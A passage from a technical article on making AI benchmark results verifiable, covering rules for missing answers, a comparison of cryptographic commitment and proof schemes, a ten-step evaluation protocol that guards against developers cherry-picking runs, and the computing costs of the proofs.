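| Treatment of the six missing answers | Mathematics: share correct | Dangerous requests: share harmful |
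|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the total | 64.9% | 5.2% |
| Count them as wrong, or as harmless | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Count them as correct, or as harmful | 66.0% | 8.0% |

Missing answers should be counted in whichever way weakens the developer's claim. If the developer claims a high score, they count as wrong, which makes the mathematics result 63.0%. If it claims a low rate of harmful answers, they count as harmful, which makes the second result 8.0%.

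Under this rule, withholding an answer never helps the developer. In the mathematics test, hiding a wrong answer leaves the score unchanged and hiding a correct one lowers it, so the verifier doesn't have to find out whether a server really crashed. Leaving missing answers out of the total would reward the developer for withholding wrong ones. Allowing new seeds for them would do the same. If the model answered such questions correctly half the time, rerunning the six would add 1.5 points on average.

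Under this rule, an honest developer can lose up to three points in this example, so there needs to be a way to avoid losing answers. Song estimates that if a proof attempt fails one time in 32 and the provider makes four independent attempts, all four fail about once in a million. With 200 answers, the chance of losing at least one would be about one in 5,000. The one-in-32 failure rate is an assumption, and attempts are not independent if a whole data center loses power. But a deadline that allows a day or two for retries makes it unlikely that an honest developer would lose six answers.

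A company may want to use the same test to advertise a model's skill in biology and to assure a regulator that this skill is limited. It should then report both bounds, 63% to 66% in the mathematics example, so that each reader can use the one less favorable to the claim they are checking.

The rules must also define a missing answer. A refusal written by the model is an answer, and the proof covers it, but a request blocked by a separate classifier produces no text. Song's design accepts an empty response with a public code indicating that an external classifier blocked the request before the main model ran, but the proof does not cover the classifier. A developer could therefore run the model on 200 dangerous requests, find ten harmful answers, and report that the classifier had blocked those ten requests. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the classifier too and prove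 each of its decisions, which Song's design permits under a separate model identifier. Without those proofs, a blocked request should count as missing.

### Existing schemes for committed evaluations

Published systems cover different parts of this problem. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose a commitment scheme for evaluations in which language models grade other models' answers. They are concerned that a judge may score an answer differently if told which model wrote it. They had three models answer 58 questions and seven models score the answers, first without and then with the name of the model that wrote each one.

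In one protocol, each judge hashes its score with a secret salt and records the hash on a blockchain. The system then reveals which model wrote the answer, and the judge publishes its score and salt. A program on the blockchain checks them against the hash, so the judge can't adjust its score after the model is revealed.

The protocol does not fix the random numbers behind the answers or the scores. The three models wrote their answers at temperature 0.5 or 1. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that the models changed sides from run to run on political questions, and that they themselves chose conflicting answers to see how judges would react. That choice is reasonable in a study of judges, because each judge saw the same stored answer twice. In a benchmark, the same choice would be per-question selection, made before anyone committed to anything. A judge's operator could likewise sample several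 scores and commit to one, or refuse to open the commitment after learning the name.

Their results also show why readers need a full list of tries. For subjective questions, the paper lists all 18 pairs of judge and writer that it tested. The smallest p-value is 0.0042, which looks strong by itself, but multiplying it by 18 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05. Readers can make this correction only because the table includes the other 17 results.

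| Scheme | What the participants fix in advance | Seed for sampling tokens | Record of discarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pardasani and Singh | Each judge's score, before the judge learns the writer's name | Not fixed | Committed scores only |
| *NanoZK* | The weights | Not part of the statement | None |
| FlashProve | The weights | None, because it checks greedy tokens | None |
| Lim and Yong | Values passed between parts of the model | Not covered; their seed chooses what to audit | One commitment per request, but not in the software |
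| Song | Weights, hidden prompts and a sampling key | Provider can change it with a new server nonce | Public outage log, no request counter |
| Solberg | Weights and arithmetic | Fixed by the client's nonce | Left to the client |

*NanoZK* and FlashProve can still prove that a benchmark answer, or at least a greedy token, came from the committed model. Solberg's system is the only one in the table that proves a complete sampled answer was generated with a seed the prover didn't choose. It needs an outside nonce and a register to support a complete evaluation.

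### A complete protocol

The following protocol combines these parts for a developer that wants to publish a score on a known benchmark:

1. **The evaluator publishes the rules.** They fix the questions, the number of answers to each, the grader, the deadlines and the treatment of missing answers. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient grader or scoring rule after seeing the answers.
2. **The developer fixes its model and settings.** It computes a digest D of the weight commitment, the arithmetic constants, the exact prompts, the sampling and stopping rules, a future beacon round with a rule for its failure, and the claim it wants to support. This stops the developer from adapting the model to a known seed.
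3. **The developer enters D in the register under its own name.** The register accepts one entry per developer, test and release, and outsiders publish the register's latest hash before the beacon round. This blocks backdating, as well as the trick of registering fifty digests and keeping the luckiest.
4. **The evaluator publishes a nonce, and later the beacon publishes its value.** Anyone can hash D, the nonce and the beacon value together to get a master seed Z. The developer can't grind Z, and neither a dishonest evaluator nor a dishonest beacon operator can choose it alone.
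5. **Everyone computes the nonces for the answers.** The nonce for answer j to question i is the SHA-256 hash of Z, i and j. It takes the place of the client's nonce in Solberg's formula for the seed. The developer can't redraw a single answer or refuse a nonce it dislikes, because all of the nonces are already public.
6. **The developer runs the model and publishes every answer by the first deadline.** If a machine fails, the developer restarts it with the same nonces. This removes the crash as an excuse for a second draw.
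7. **The developer publishes a proof for every answer by the second deadline.** Each proof covers the entire computation, every sampled token and the point where the answer ends. The developer therefore can't use another model, exploit rounding, change a digit or cut off an answer before the model contradicts itself.
8. **Verifiers check the proofs and grade the answers.** They convert the official prompts into tokens themselves and take the weight commitment and constants from the register entry. This exposes hidden instructions and altered questions.
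9. **The evaluator counts each missing, late or invalid answer against the claim.** Withholding bad answers then gains nothing.
10. **The register adds the score to the entry.** It does so even if the developer has lost interest in the result, so an unfavorable run stays visible.

### What the protocol costs

Solberg's prover takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a Qwen2.5-32B request with 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer combined, which costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. An evaluation with 200 questions and four answers to each needs 800 proofs, which take about 20.6 GPU-hours and cost about $51. Eight GPUs would finish in under three hours. Sampling four answers per question instead of one also halves the standard deviation, so a developer that managed an undetected second run would gain 1.0 point instead of 2.0.

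The cost of a proof grows faster than the length of the answer. A request of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds to prove, so 800 of them need 88 GPU-hours and cost about $221. Proving four requests of 4,096 tokens together lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per request, but all four prompts must have the same length, and so must all four answers. Four samples of one question share a prompt, but their answers will rarely have the same number of tokens.

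The 800 proofs are 134.8 MiB each, or 105 GiB in total, and a verifier needs about 4.2 hours on one processor core to check them all. The evaluator could reduce these figures by using a second beacon value, published after the first deadline, to choose 80 answers to prove. Proving would then cost about $5. If a developer had forged 40 of the 800 answers, enough to add five points, the chance that none of them was chosen would be 1.3%. The evaluator would have to reject the whole report if any proof failed or was missing, because the forgeries would otherwise be worth the risk.

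When the weights are public, anyone with a suitable GPU can check a finished answer even more cheaply by running the integer model over it in a single pass and comparing every token. Solberg's software processes 4,096 tokens in 1.3 seconds, so checking all 800 answers at that speed takes roughly 17 minutes and costs less than a dollar. The proofs are for readers who don't have such a GPU. Like a proof, rerunning an answer doesn't reveal discarded runs, so everything else in the protocol is still necessary.

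A developer with a confidential model can't use this proof, because it doesn't hide the weights. A reader could recover every weight from roughly 19,000 proofs, which 24 evaluations would supply at 800 proofs each. The available alternatives each have a limitation. FlashProve hides the weights but doesn't check sampling. Song's design does both, and the protocol could supply its server nonce from Z, leaving the provider nothing to redraw, but the proof would still usually miss a single changed token. An enclave that reports every start to the register would cover the whole computation without revealing the weights, but readers would have to trust the chip's maker.
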